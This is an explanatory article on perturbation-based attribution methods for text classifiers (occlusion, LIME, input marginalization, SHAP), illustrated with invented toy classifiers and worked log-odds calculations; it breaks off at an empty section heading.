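# Deleting words or replacing them: LIME, occlusion and counterfactual token replacement as explanations of text classifiers

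## Explaining one decision of a text classifier by changing its input

A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier, for example, takes a film review and returns probabilities for "positive" and "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their parameters from training data rather than following rules a person wrote, so the parameters don't give a readable reason for a decision. One way to explain a decision is to change the text slightly, run the classifier again, and measure how much the probabilities change. If deleting "great" from a review sharply lowers the probability of "positive", the word mattered to the decision.

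In every case, a classifier has labelled one text, and someone wants to know which words in it produced the label. They can run the classifier on other texts and see its output probabilities, but they cannot look inside it.

People may have good reason to ask why a classifier made a decision, because its accuracy may not reveal that it relies on irrelevant words. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But when they checked which words had driven one of its decisions, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

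Explanation methods often have to work from a classifier's outputs alone. When Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, used ChatGPT as a sentiment classifier, they had no access to its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the numbers representing the input change). They therefore couldn't use gradient-based explanations and deleted words instead. Some researchers distrust gradients for text even when they are available. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, point out that a gradient describes an infinitesimal change to the numbers that represent a word, and no text corresponds to the changed numbers. Changing actual words avoids this problem, although Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion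 and Language Modeling*, concedes that a classifier's behaviour close to a text sometimes does indicate its behaviour further away.

This method needs probabilities that change when the input changes. Huang et al. found ChatGPT's stated confidences too coarse for this, because the confidences come in such large steps that removing one word from a long sentence often doesn't change them.

### Tokens, scores and log-odds

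A token is the unit of text that a model processes, which can be a word, a piece of a word, or a punctuation mark. Common short words are usually single tokens, so in a sentence like "It is great fun" each word is one token.

An attribution score represents how much one word or token counted for or against a given label in one decision. The score is positive if the word counted for the label and negative if it counted against it.

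The obvious way to get such a score is to subtract the probability after the change from the probability before it. The trouble is that probabilities get squeezed near 0 and 1. A classifier that is already at 0.98 has almost no room left to rise, however strong the next piece of evidence. The usual cure is the log-odds, here with base 2:

log-odds(p) = log₂( p / (1 − p) )

On a base-2 log-odds scale, a probability of 1/2 is 0, and each additional point doubles the odds. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the log-odds by about 0.06, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises them by about 1, because the odds increase from 49:1 to 99:1. When a single word is changed, its attribution score is the log-odds of the original text minus the log-odds of the altered text.

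Harbecke and Alt use a different scale. They subtract plain probabilities, so their scores run from −1 to 1. Raw scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without a conversion.

The computation these methods need can be measured in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of a model on one text. Testing the effect of deleting each word of a 20-word review separately takes 21 forward passes, one for the original and one for each shortened version.

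### Delete or replace, one word or many

Nearly all the methods come from choosing how to change a word and how many words to change at once.

Deleting a word is the simplest way to change it, but it can make the text ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive but labels any ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which the classifier labels negative. Deleting a dull word might break the sentence just as badly and produce the same drop in the positive score, so the drop doesn't show that the classifier treated "masterpiece" as a sign of positive sentiment. In a negative review, deletions would hardly change the output, because the classifier labels both broken grammar and bad opinions as negative. The scores would mostly measure how the classifier treats grammar rather than sentiment.

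A text like "It's a ." is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the texts in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's output for it may be unreliable. Harbecke and Alt's classifier is a thought experiment, and researchers disagree about how unreliable real classifiers are on such inputs.

The alternative is to put another plausible word in the gap. A masked language model, such as BERT, can suggest one because it gives a probability to every token that could fill a gap in a text. BERT's developers trained it by hiding 15% of the words and having it predict them. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film review that describes a work as "a good stepping stone" for its director. With "stepping" hidden, BERT gives a probability of 0.979 to "stepping", 0.005 to "rolling" and 0.002 to "casting". The language model is separate from the classifier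 and only supplies candidate words, which takes some additional forward passes.

Methods also differ in how many words they change at once. Changing one word at a time gives each word its own score directly, but it misses the importance of words that provide similar evidence. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", deleting either alone may barely change the classifier's output, so both will look unimportant. Changing several words at once can reveal their importance, but a 20-word review has over a million subsets of words, so any practical method has to sample some of them and then divide the change in output fairly among the individual words.

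Crossing the two choices gives a small grid:

| | Delete | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| **One word at a time** | Leave-one-out (occlusion) | Input marginalization; targeted swap |
| **Many words at once** | LIME | LIME with generated samples |

Leave-one-out deletes one word and scores it by the change in the classifier's output. LIME deletes random sets of words, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's weights as the words' scores. Input marginalization replaces one word with a language model's candidates for that position and averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. LIME with generated samples also deletes random sets of words, but a language model fills the gaps before the classifier runs. The targeted swap replaces a word with one alternative that the investigator has chosen in advance to test a hypothesis.

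The grid simplifies a scheme from *Explaining by Removing*, in which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises the results for a person to read. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and they built more than 60 new methods this way. The grid's columns correspond to how a method removes a feature, and its rows roughly to how it summarises the results. The methods in every cell track the classifier's output for one label.

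Covert's team also give a theoretical argument for the right-hand column. They show that averaging over a feature's likely values, given all the other features, is the only way of removing it that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This supports replacement, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting scores are more accurate for a given classifier when the language model is imperfect. Pham's team tested this for single words and found no evidence of an improvement.

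The targeted swap fits the scheme badly because it isn't a removal in the relevant sense. Replacing "great" with "terrible" takes away one piece of information and adds another.

### Where the methods came from

In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed comparing a classifier's prediction with and without a feature, and treating the difference as that feature's importance. Zeiler and Fergus applied this idea to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 preprint formally published in 2014. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", after a ball that was also in the photograph. LIME followed in February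 2016. In December of that year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky published *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, in which they erased words from the inputs of sentiment classifiers. They found that some words had negative importance, meaning that the classifier did better without them. One was "shame", in a favourable review of a film that "evokes shame" in the guilty. In 2020, two groups published methods that use a language model to replace words. Harbecke and Alt published theirs in April, and Kim, Yi and colleagues followed in October with *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, which they believed was the first paper to raise the out-of-distribution problem for text. Pham's team then combined BERT with LIME.

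### Three different questions

LIME, occlusion and counterfactual token replacement are used to answer different questions, so they aren't quite competing measurements of one quantity, the "true" importance of a word.

Deletion shows how the classifier's output changes when a word is absent. LIME averages this effect over many texts from which other words are absent too. Input marginalization shows how the output changes when the word is replaced by others likely to appear in its place, which measures how much information the word gave the classifier beyond what it could get from the context. A targeted swap shows the effect of replacing the word with one particular alternative.

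Kim's team gives an example with three replacements for one token, the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier labels the original sentence with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the comma with a padding symbol, a filler with no meaning, lowers the probability to 0.890, a drop of about 2.5 in base-2 log-odds. Replacing it with "a" lowers the probability to 0.977, a drop of about 0.1. Replacing it with "not", which gives "clearly not great fun", lowers the probability to 0.457, a drop of about 5.8.

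The comma is surely not evidence about the film, and the 2.5-point change looks like a reaction to a damaged sentence. The 5.8-point change is real, but it measures the effect of putting "not" in that position rather than the importance of the comma. BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it barely affects the average in input marginalization. A test of whether the classifier handles negation, however, should use the "not" version directly, regardless of its probability.

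### An invented classifier

With a real classifier nobody knows the right answer in advance, which makes it hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. A made-up classifier with known rules gets rid of that problem. The one below is pure invention, far simpler than anything in use, and every method can be tried on it with pencil and paper. It computes the log-odds of "positive" as follows:

- start from −1
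- add 2 if "great" or "good" is present
- add 2 if "fun" is present
- subtract 3 if "no" is present
- subtract 1 if "It" or "is" has been deleted

"It" and "is" carry no sentiment, but the last rule includes them to imitate an error caused by broken grammar, similar to Harbecke and Alt's "masterpiece" example. Deleting one or both words triggers the rule once, while replacing them doesn't trigger it.

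The text to explain is "It is great fun". Its log-odds are −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability of "positive" is 8/9. A few altered versions show the rules in action:

| Text | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is great fun | 3 | 8/9 |
| It is good fun | 3 | 8/9 |
| It is fun | 1 | 2/3 |
| It is no fun | −2 | 1/5 |
| is great fun | 2 | 4/5 |
| This is great fun | 3 | 8/9 |

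Different changes to the same word can have different effects on the classifier's score, and all of these measurements describe the classifier correctly. For example, deleting "great" might lower the score by 2 points, while replacing it with "good" leaves the score unchanged and replacing it with "no" lowers it by 5. Averaging over likely replacements could give almost any drop between 0 and 5, depending on the probability the language model assigns to each candidate.

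The word "It" is more troublesome. Deleting it lowers the output by 1 point, but replacing it with "This" leaves the output unchanged. The deletion score correctly reflects the classifier's behavior, since the output really is lower for "is great fun". Whether this belongs in the explanation depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who expects many clipped, ungrammatical reviews would want to know about it. But someone who wants to know why this complete, grammatical sentence was classified as positive could be misled by a score that gives a point of importance to a word with no bearing on the sentiment.

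## Leaving out one word at a time

Leave-one-out, which many papers call occlusion, is the simplest of the deletion methods:

1. Choose a label, run the classifier on the full text x, and note the probability f(x) it gives that label.
2. Remove word i, leave all the other words alone, and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new probability from the old one.
4. Put word i back and repeat with the next word, until every word has a score.

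As a formula, the attribution score of word i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

or, on the log-odds scale,

a_i = log-odds(f(x)) − log-odds(f(x without word i))

The invented classifier gives "It is great fun" a log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.89. Deleting each word in turn gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Text left | Log-odds left | Score (log-odds) | Score (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
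| It | is great fun | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| is | It great fun | 2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| great | It is fun | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| fun | It is great | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |

"Great" and "fun" rightly get the most points, but "It" and "is" together get a third of the total, only because of the rule about broken grammar. Someone who saw the outputs but not the rules couldn't tell whether "is" was weak praise or just grammatically necessary.

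The scores also sum to 6, even though deleting all four words together lowers the log-odds by only 5, from 3 to −2. The sum is too high because the grammar rule applies only once, however many words are missing.

### When the scale changes the ranking

Within one text, probabilities and log-odds give the same order of words from most positive to most negative, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability rises. The order can differ if words are ranked by the size of their effect, ignoring the sign. Suppose the classifier gives a text a probability of 0.90. Deleting one word lowers it to 0.80, and deleting another raises it to 0.98. The first deletion has the larger effect in probability (0.10 against 0.08), but the second has twice the effect in log-odds (2.4 against 1.2).

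This matters in an example from Harbecke, where a classifier built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, labelled "good film, but very glum." as positive. When words were deleted and scored by the change in probability, "good" got 0.98 and the other words got almost nothing. Since deleting "good" lowered the probability by 0.98, it must have started at 0.98 or higher, and deleting "glum" could not have raised it by more than 0.02. In base-2 log-odds, a rise from 0.98 to 0.998 is more than 3 points.

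Li and colleagues used yet another scale. They divided the increase in loss after erasing a word by the original loss, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the tables use the sign given here.) Scores can't go below −1 but have no upper limit. "Masterpiece" averaged 104 in their most accurate model. A fall in probability from 0.99 to about 0.35 would produce that score, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.35 would score only about 9. A huge score may therefore depend more on how confident the classifier was at the start than on how far the probability fell.

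Occlusion scores also depend on which output f stands for. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, ran occlusion on English sentence pairs and their translations into four languages, then checked whether matching words got similar scores. The average rank correlation was 0.148 when f was the score of the predicted label and 0.205 when f was the loss on the correct label. Both correlations are low, and computing the loss requires knowing the correct label.

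### Ways of taking a word out

"Remove word i" can mean several things for a transformer, a type of neural network that includes BERT. A transformer like BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds another list that encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates every token's numbers using a weighted average over all the tokens in the text. The weights, called attention, sum to 1.

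Here is what happens to "It is great fun" when "great" goes:

| Method | What is in position 3 | Position of "fun" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete and close the gap | "fun" | 3 |
| Insert a placeholder | the placeholder's embedding | 4 |
| Use a zero vector | zeros, plus the position numbers | 4 |
| Hide through the attention mask | a token that the others can't draw on | 4 |

Deletion changes more than the missing word. Every later token moves up one position, and "is" now stands next to "fun".

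A placeholder keeps the positions but adds a symbol with effects of its own. The mask token (MASK) has a trained meaning in BERT, which learned to predict the words hidden behind it, but the later training on labelled reviews usually doesn't include it. The unknown-word token (UNK) stands for strings outside the model's vocabulary, and it rarely appears in training because modern vocabularies can build nearly any word from pieces. The padding token (PAD) fills short texts up to a common length, and the software normally hides it from the other tokens. If it stays visible in the middle of a sentence, the classifier is processing a kind of input that was almost absent from its training. Kim's team got 2.5 points for a comma by inserting a padding symbol. If the software hides PAD automatically, inserting it amounts to using the attention mask.

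Replacing a word's embedding with a zero vector isn't neutral. No real word has an embedding of zeros, and the slot keeps its position information and can still receive attention.

The attention mask works at the averaging step. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to "It", "is", "great" and "fun". Masking "great" sets its weight to 0 and rescales the others to 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57 so that they sum to 1. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in an appendix of *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe this procedure and note that, unlike deletion, it keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. The main paper recommends the attention mask or the mask token for ordinarily trained classifiers, because these two methods reduce accuracy the least.

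Replacing a word's embedding with a zero vector or hiding the word with an attention mask requires access to the model's internals. With a commercial system that only accepts text, deletion is often the only option.

Deleting words and replacing them can give very different explanations. Harbecke scored the same texts by deleting words and by replacing them with the unknown-word token. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73 for judging how two sentences relate, 0.64 for film sentiment, and 0.35 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammar isn't too surprising, since a missing word and an unknown word damage grammar in different ways.

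Transformers process tokens, but people generally want scores for words. If a tokenizer splits "unfunny" into "un" and "funny", deleting only "un" leaves "funny", so the score measures the difference between those two words rather than the effect of removing "unfunny". Deleting all of a word's tokens together avoids this.

### Redundant words

Leave-one-out fails badly when two words do the same job. Take a second invented classifier, which starts at −2 and adds 5 if "great" or "superb" is present. One of them is enough, and having both adds nothing further. For "A great, superb film" the results are:

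| Text | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A great, superb film | 3 |
| A superb film | 3 |
| A great film | 3 |
| A film | −2 |

Both words score 0, although together they are worth 5 points and are the only reason the classifier labels the review positive. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the classifier ignored the word.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) made the same objection with an even smaller example. An OR expression equals 1 if at least one side is 1, so hiding either 1 in "1 OR 1" leaves the answer unchanged. Changing one value at a time therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that both are irrelevant. They called the one-at-a-time approach "myopic". Their criticism applied to, among others, the method Kononenko had proposed with Robnik-Šikonja two years earlier.

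They solved this by looking at every subset of the values. If both sides are unknown and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the answer is 1 is 3/4. Learning that either side is 1 raises this to 1, and learning the other side as well adds nothing. The total gain is therefore 1/4, and by symmetry each value gets 1/8. This way of dividing a joint effect is called the Shapley value, a term from game theory. If we start from the text with both words deleted, the same method gives "great" and "superb" 2.5 points each. Longer texts have too many subsets to compute the shares exactly.

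This kind of repetition is common in real reviews. A reviewer who loved a film will probably say so more than once, so deleting any single word may change the classifier's prediction least in the most emphatic reviews.

### Negation and other neighbours

The first invented classifier adds up its rules, so "fun" scores 2 even in "It is no fun". A better classifier would treat "fun" differently after "no". Suppose a third classifier adds 2 for "good", subtracts 2 for "bad", reverses the sign when "not" comes directly before either word, and ignores everything else.

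| Text | Log-odds of "positive" | Score of "not" | Score of "good" or "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | 2 | – | 2 |
| The film is not good | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| The film is bad | −2 | – | −2 |
| The film is not bad | 2 | 4 | 2 |

"Good" counts for the positive label in the first sentence and against it in the second. In the last one, "bad" counts for the positive label. These scores are correct, because deleting "bad" leaves "The film is not" and the classifier's score falls back to 0. But they would look like a bug to anyone who expects each word to have a fixed sentiment, and a word's score in one review can't be assumed to hold in another.

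The two scores also overlap. In "The film is not good" they add up to −6, although the sentence is only 2 points below neutral. Deleting "not good" as a single phrase gives −2, which describes the sentence more sensibly. But someone has to decide which phrases to test, and even a four-word sentence contains ten runs of one or more adjacent words.

With a real classifier, the scores can show where it mishandled the context. Besides "shame", Li and colleagues found negative scores for words including "enjoying", in a negative review that contained the line "i should be enjoying this", and "bonehead", in a positive review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Erasing "enjoying" removed about 81% of the loss, and erasing "bonehead" about 82%. The classifier seems to have relied on each word's usual sentiment even though the surrounding words indicated the opposite.

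### What a score supports

A leave-one-out score measures only how much a particular output depends on a particular word being present, given all the other words and the chosen way of removing it. Hase and colleagues point out that, for a single trained model, the change in the input clearly caused the change in the output.

They object that people mistake the score for a measure of how the model learned to treat the word as evidence. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each decision by replacing the word with the mask token. Every score is then f(word) − f(MASK). The mask token never appeared in the sentiment training, so f(MASK) depends largely on things like the training settings and the model's random starting values.

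Suppose the classifier gives "decent" a probability of 0.7. If f(MASK) is 0.5, "decent" scores 0.2 and looks like positive evidence. If a retrained copy also gives "decent" 0.7 but has an f(MASK) of 0.8, the score is −0.1. Both scores are accurate measurements, but the sign changes because of f(MASK), not because of anything either model learned about "decent".

### Language models as classifiers

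Huang and colleagues ran leave-one-out on ChatGPT in 2023, using 100 film-review sentences and taking ChatGPT's stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1, as f(x). ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify sentences with missing words, so they told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. They also had to keep the prompt identical for the full and shortened sentences, because changing the prompt in effect changes the classifier.

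Most words scored exactly 0. The share was 82.6% when the prompt asked for an explanation before the label, and 54.5% when it asked for the label first. In one example, ChatGPT gave a confidence of 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". Deleting "ever" changed nothing, and deleting "greatest" as well lowered the confidence only to 0.80. It stayed at 0.80 when both hyphenated adjectives were also deleted.

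Rounding alone can ruin the scores. Suppose the first invented classifier rounded its probabilities to the nearest 0.25. The probability for "It is great fun" would go from 0.89 to 1, and those for all four shortened versions would round to 0.75. Every word would then score 0.25, so "great" would look no more important than "It". Using log-odds wouldn't help, because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds.

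If a system reveals its next-token probabilities, the probability of the label word is a much finer measure than a confidence written as text, but using it might not remove all the zeros. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT can often infer a missing word and treat the gap as a typing error. In that case the output doesn't depend on the word being there, even if it depends heavily on the word's meaning.

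## Deleting many words at once with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes random words from a text to create many variants, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on them, and takes its scores from that model, called the surrogate. The surrogate only has to approximate the classifier on variants of one text, which is much easier than approximating it on all texts.

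For a text with d distinct words, the procedure is:

1. Choose a label and split the text into words.
2. Pick a random number of words to delete, then pick that many words at random. Record the choice as a mask z, a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word deleted.
3. Run the classifier on the damaged text x and note its output f(x) for the label.
4. Give the sample a weight π, which is larger the closer the damaged text is to the original.
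5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. Fit the surrogate to all the samples, and report its largest weights.

The surrogate is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, and the fit minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ) )² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum is the weighted squared loss, which adds up the squared gaps between the classifier's outputs and the surrogate's estimates, with more weight on nearby texts. The second sum is a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that with thousands of samples and a few dozen words this penalty is too small to matter. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues instead chose K words with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and then fitted ordinary least squares to those K words.

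### All 16 masks by hand

"It is great fun" has four words and therefore only 16 masks, so there is no need to sample. Suppose every mask has equal weight, there is no ridge penalty, and the target is the log-odds from the first invented classifier:

| Kept from "It is" | "great fun" kept | Only "great" kept | Only "fun" kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| It | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
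| is | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (nothing) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With equal weights, a word's score is the average output for texts with the word minus the average output for texts without it. The average output is 1.25 for the eight texts with "great" and −0.75 for the other eight, so "great" scores 2, as does "fun". The average output is 0.5 for the texts with "It" and 0 for the others, so "It" scores 0.5, as does "is".

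Leave-one-out gave "It" and "is" a full point each. In LIME's samples, deleting "It" triggers the grammar penalty only if "is" is still there. In the other half, the penalty already applies, so deleting "It" lowers the classifier's output by half a point on average. The LIME scores add up to 5, the actual drop from deleting every word, whereas the leave-one-out scores added up to 6. The grammar error still affects the explanation, but LIME counts it once and splits it between the two words whose deletion can cause it.

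The same averaging helps with redundant words, such as the two adjectives in "A great, superb film" that leave-one-out scored 0. Deleting "great" lowers the classifier's output by 5 points in the half of LIME's samples where "superb" is missing and doesn't change it in the other half, so LIME gives both words a score of 2.5.

These scores don't always match the effect of deleting a word, though. The documentation of lime, the Python package that implements the method, gives the example of a newsgroup post that a random forest labels "atheism" with a probability of 0.57. "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should leave about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This subtraction works if the classifier is close to linear around the text. For "great" and "superb", it correctly predicts a fall of 5 from deleting both words, but it predicts a fall of 2.5 from deleting "great"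 alone, when the true fall is 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues used interpretable classifiers to test how well LIME finds the words a classifier relies on. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each classifier to at most 10 words per review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A greedy procedure that removed one word at a time did substantially worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

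A small decision tree used by Mardaoui and Garreau shows why. It returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, no single deletion changes the answer, so the leave-one-out scores are all 0. Averaging each word's effect over all the masks with equal weights gives "food" 0.75 and the other two words 0.25 each.

### What the software does by default

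The original paper leaves several choices open, and most people get whatever lime does by default:

| Choice | Default for text |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 |
| Words deleted per sample | anywhere from one to all, each number equally likely |
| Target | the label's probability |
| Distance | cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all 1s |
| Kernel width | 25, on a scale that multiplies distances by 100 |
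| Surrogate | ridge regression |
| Words reported | 10 |

The cosine distance has a simple form here. If a sample keeps a share k of the words, its distance from the original is 1 − √k, whichever words they are. Mardaoui and Garreau write the weight as

π = exp( −(1 − √k)² / (2ν²) )

where ν is the kernel width on the unmultiplied scale, so the default is 0.25. (Ribeiro and colleagues have σ² where this formula has 2ν².) A sample with a quarter of its words missing gets a weight of 0.87. The weight falls to 0.50 with half the words missing and 0.14 with three quarters missing.

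That isn't very local, since the average sample has lost about half its words, and even after weighting, the average loss in a long text is around 30%. One of the samples in the documentation of eli5's *TextExplainer*, a separate implementation of LIME, starts "As my kidney , isn' any can ." Normal prose contains very little like this, so for a classifier trained on it, the out-of-distribution problem is much worse than with single deletions.

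The defaults also change the scores of the invented classifier. With the default sampling and weights, an unlimited number of samples and log-odds as the target, "It" and "is" rise from 0.5 to 0.64, while "great" and "fun" fall from 2 to 1.92. The grammar words gain because "is" is now more likely to be present when "It" is deleted. The small drop for "great" and "fun" is an artefact of the sampler, which fixes the number of deletions first. The presence of one word is therefore no longer independent of the others, and some of the surrogate's error affects the scores of unrelated words.

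Other packages have different defaults, so "LIME with default settings" can refer to different procedures. Interpreto generates 100 damaged texts by default, deletes each word with a probability of 0.5, and uses the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, as the target. ferret sets the number of samples to the square of the number of tokens, up to 5,000, so a 20-token review gets 400 samples.

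### What the weights converge to

With enough samples, the random part of the scores averages out. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's word scores settle around fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings, and they derived an exact formula for those values. When the kernel is very wide and the text is long, the formula simplifies, and a word's score is roughly proportional to the difference between the classifier's average output over samples that contain the word and the same average for a typical word in the text.

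Their formula implies that if a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, its LIME weights are the sums of the two models' LIME weights. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation can be worked out from the explanations of the trees.

For simple classifiers, LIME's weights are sensible. If a classifier only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a weight of 1 and every other word gets 0. If it needs several words at once, those words get large weights, and the others get small weights that are inversely proportional to the length of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau also studied linear classifiers that use TF-IDF, a measure of how often a word appears in a text, scaled up if the word is rare elsewhere. For these classifiers, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times its true contribution, because the software rescales every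 text's TF-IDF vector to the same length, so deleting some words increases the values of those that remain. The factor is the same for every word, so the ranking doesn't change.

They checked the theory by running LIME 100 times at its default settings on Yelp reviews of around 30 distinct words, and the results matched it well. The classifiers were decision trees and linear models, so these results don't show that LIME gives sensible weights for a transformer, which reacts to word order and broken sentences in ways those classifiers can't.

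### Kernel width

The kernel width determines what LIME's scores measure. If the original text is among the samples and there is no ridge penalty, a very narrow kernel leaves only the texts with one word missing, and the scores become leave-one-out scores. The scores of "great" and "superb" would then fall from 2.5 back to 0. A wide kernel gives a nearly empty text as much weight as a nearly complete one.

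Changing the width can even reverse the sign of a word's score. The third invented classifier adds 2 for "not bad" but subtracts 2 for "bad" alone. If each word of "The film is not bad" is kept in a share p of the samples, independently of the others, the score of "bad" is −2 + 4p. The score is about 2 when nearly all words are kept, 0.8 when 70% are, 0 when half are, and negative below that.

Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal in a real explanation. The word "came" had a negative weight at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2. The default width is 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

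In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare their own variant with standard LIME and give the default kernel width as 0.75, but in the lime package that is the default for tabular data. The default for text is 25. If they ran the text explainer at 0.75, a 20-word review with one word missing would have had a weight of about 0.003, and the baseline wouldn't have been LIME as most people use it.

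### Repeated words

By default, lime treats a text as a bag of words, so it deletes every "not" in the text together and gives the word a single score. In "The plot is not good but the acting is not bad", the first "not" lowers the third invented classifier's output and the second raises it. With equal weights, the combined score is exactly 0, as if negation were irrelevant.

The positional setting gives each occurrence its own score, here −2 and 2. The documentation recommends it only for classifiers that use word order, as every ordinary transformer does. By default, the setting replaces each deleted word with the string "UNKWORDZ", which isn't a special token in a model like BERT, so the tokenizer splits it into meaningless pieces. Users can avoid this by supplying a better placeholder, such as the model's own mask token.

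Scoring positions separately also requires estimating more weights. According to eli5's documentation, its position-dependent option can be noisier and may need more samples. The rule for splitting text into words also matters. The lime package splits at anything that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, so "isn't" becomes the fragments "isn" and "t".

### SHAP: the same deletions with other weights

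SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also runs the classifier on texts with many words missing, but it combines the results into Shapley values, the method that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used to divide credit between redundant features. For a text of n words, the effect of adding a word to a set S of other words gets the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. This gives every size of S the same total influence, while LIME with equal weights gives every individual set the same influence. The two methods agree on both of the examples above, but not when three words have to appear together. If the three words are jointly worth 1 point, equal-weight LIME gives each of them 1/4 and SHAP gives each of them 1/3. Unlike LIME's scores, SHAP's always add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the baseline output, a property that Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations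 Cannot Be Read*, call local accuracy. In practice, a version called KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression on sampled deletions, like LIME's but with a different weighting rule. The texts it uses are just as broken as LIME's.

### When two runs disagree

A 30-word text has about a billion possible masks, and LIME samples 5,000 of them. Another run draws different masks and returns slightly different scores. Zia and Malik describe this instability as documented, and Mihaila and colleagues write that LIME's explanations are sensitive to the sampling, the kernel width and how the surrogate is fitted.

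Ribeiro and colleagues were more optimistic. They called the method fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples by closeness to the original text. That reason is strange because weighting discounts many of the samples. For a long text, the default 5,000 carry about as much information as 3,300 equally weighted ones.

The real source of the noise is the surrogate's misfit. If a classifier is perfectly linear in the presence of words, every run recovers the same weights, give or take the tiny ridge penalty. If it isn't, the gaps between classifier and surrogate land on different words depending on which masks come up. The surrogate for "A great, superb film" is off by 1.25 points on every sample, and with equally likely masks each score then varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5/√n, where n is the number of samples:

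| Samples | Typical variation in each score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 |

This variation affects every word, including those that the classifier ignores. Suppose the review also contained 20 irrelevant words. At 100 samples, one of them would typically score about 0.5 or -0.5, and on the next run it would be a different one. "Great" and "superb" would stay on top, but their order would be random because they are tied at 2.5. So a change in the highlighted words isn't always alarming, but it matters much more if a word with a large score drops out.

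Theory is little help in choosing the number of samples. Mardaoui and Garreau guarantee stable weights once that number exceeds a bound that grows with d⁹ and with e^(10/ν²). At the default width, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. The bound covers the worst case, and 5,000 samples were plenty in their experiments.

Running LIME several times with different random seeds shows how much each score varies. If the spread is too wide, quadrupling the number of samples should halve it. The lime package also lets users fix the seed, which makes an explanation reproducible but no more accurate, because every run repeats the same random error.

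Researchers have proposed many repairs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, sorts them by the part of the procedure they change and the problem they address. Mihaila and colleagues list several meant to make LIME more stable. DLIME makes the choice of samples deterministic, S-LIME uses hypothesis tests, BayLIME fits a Bayesian surrogate, and GLIME and OptiLIME revise the sampling or the weighting. As they note, these methods typically still hide or delete words, so they can explain more consistently how the classifier handles broken text. A deterministic sample has the same weakness as a fixed seed.

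### A surrogate that fits badly

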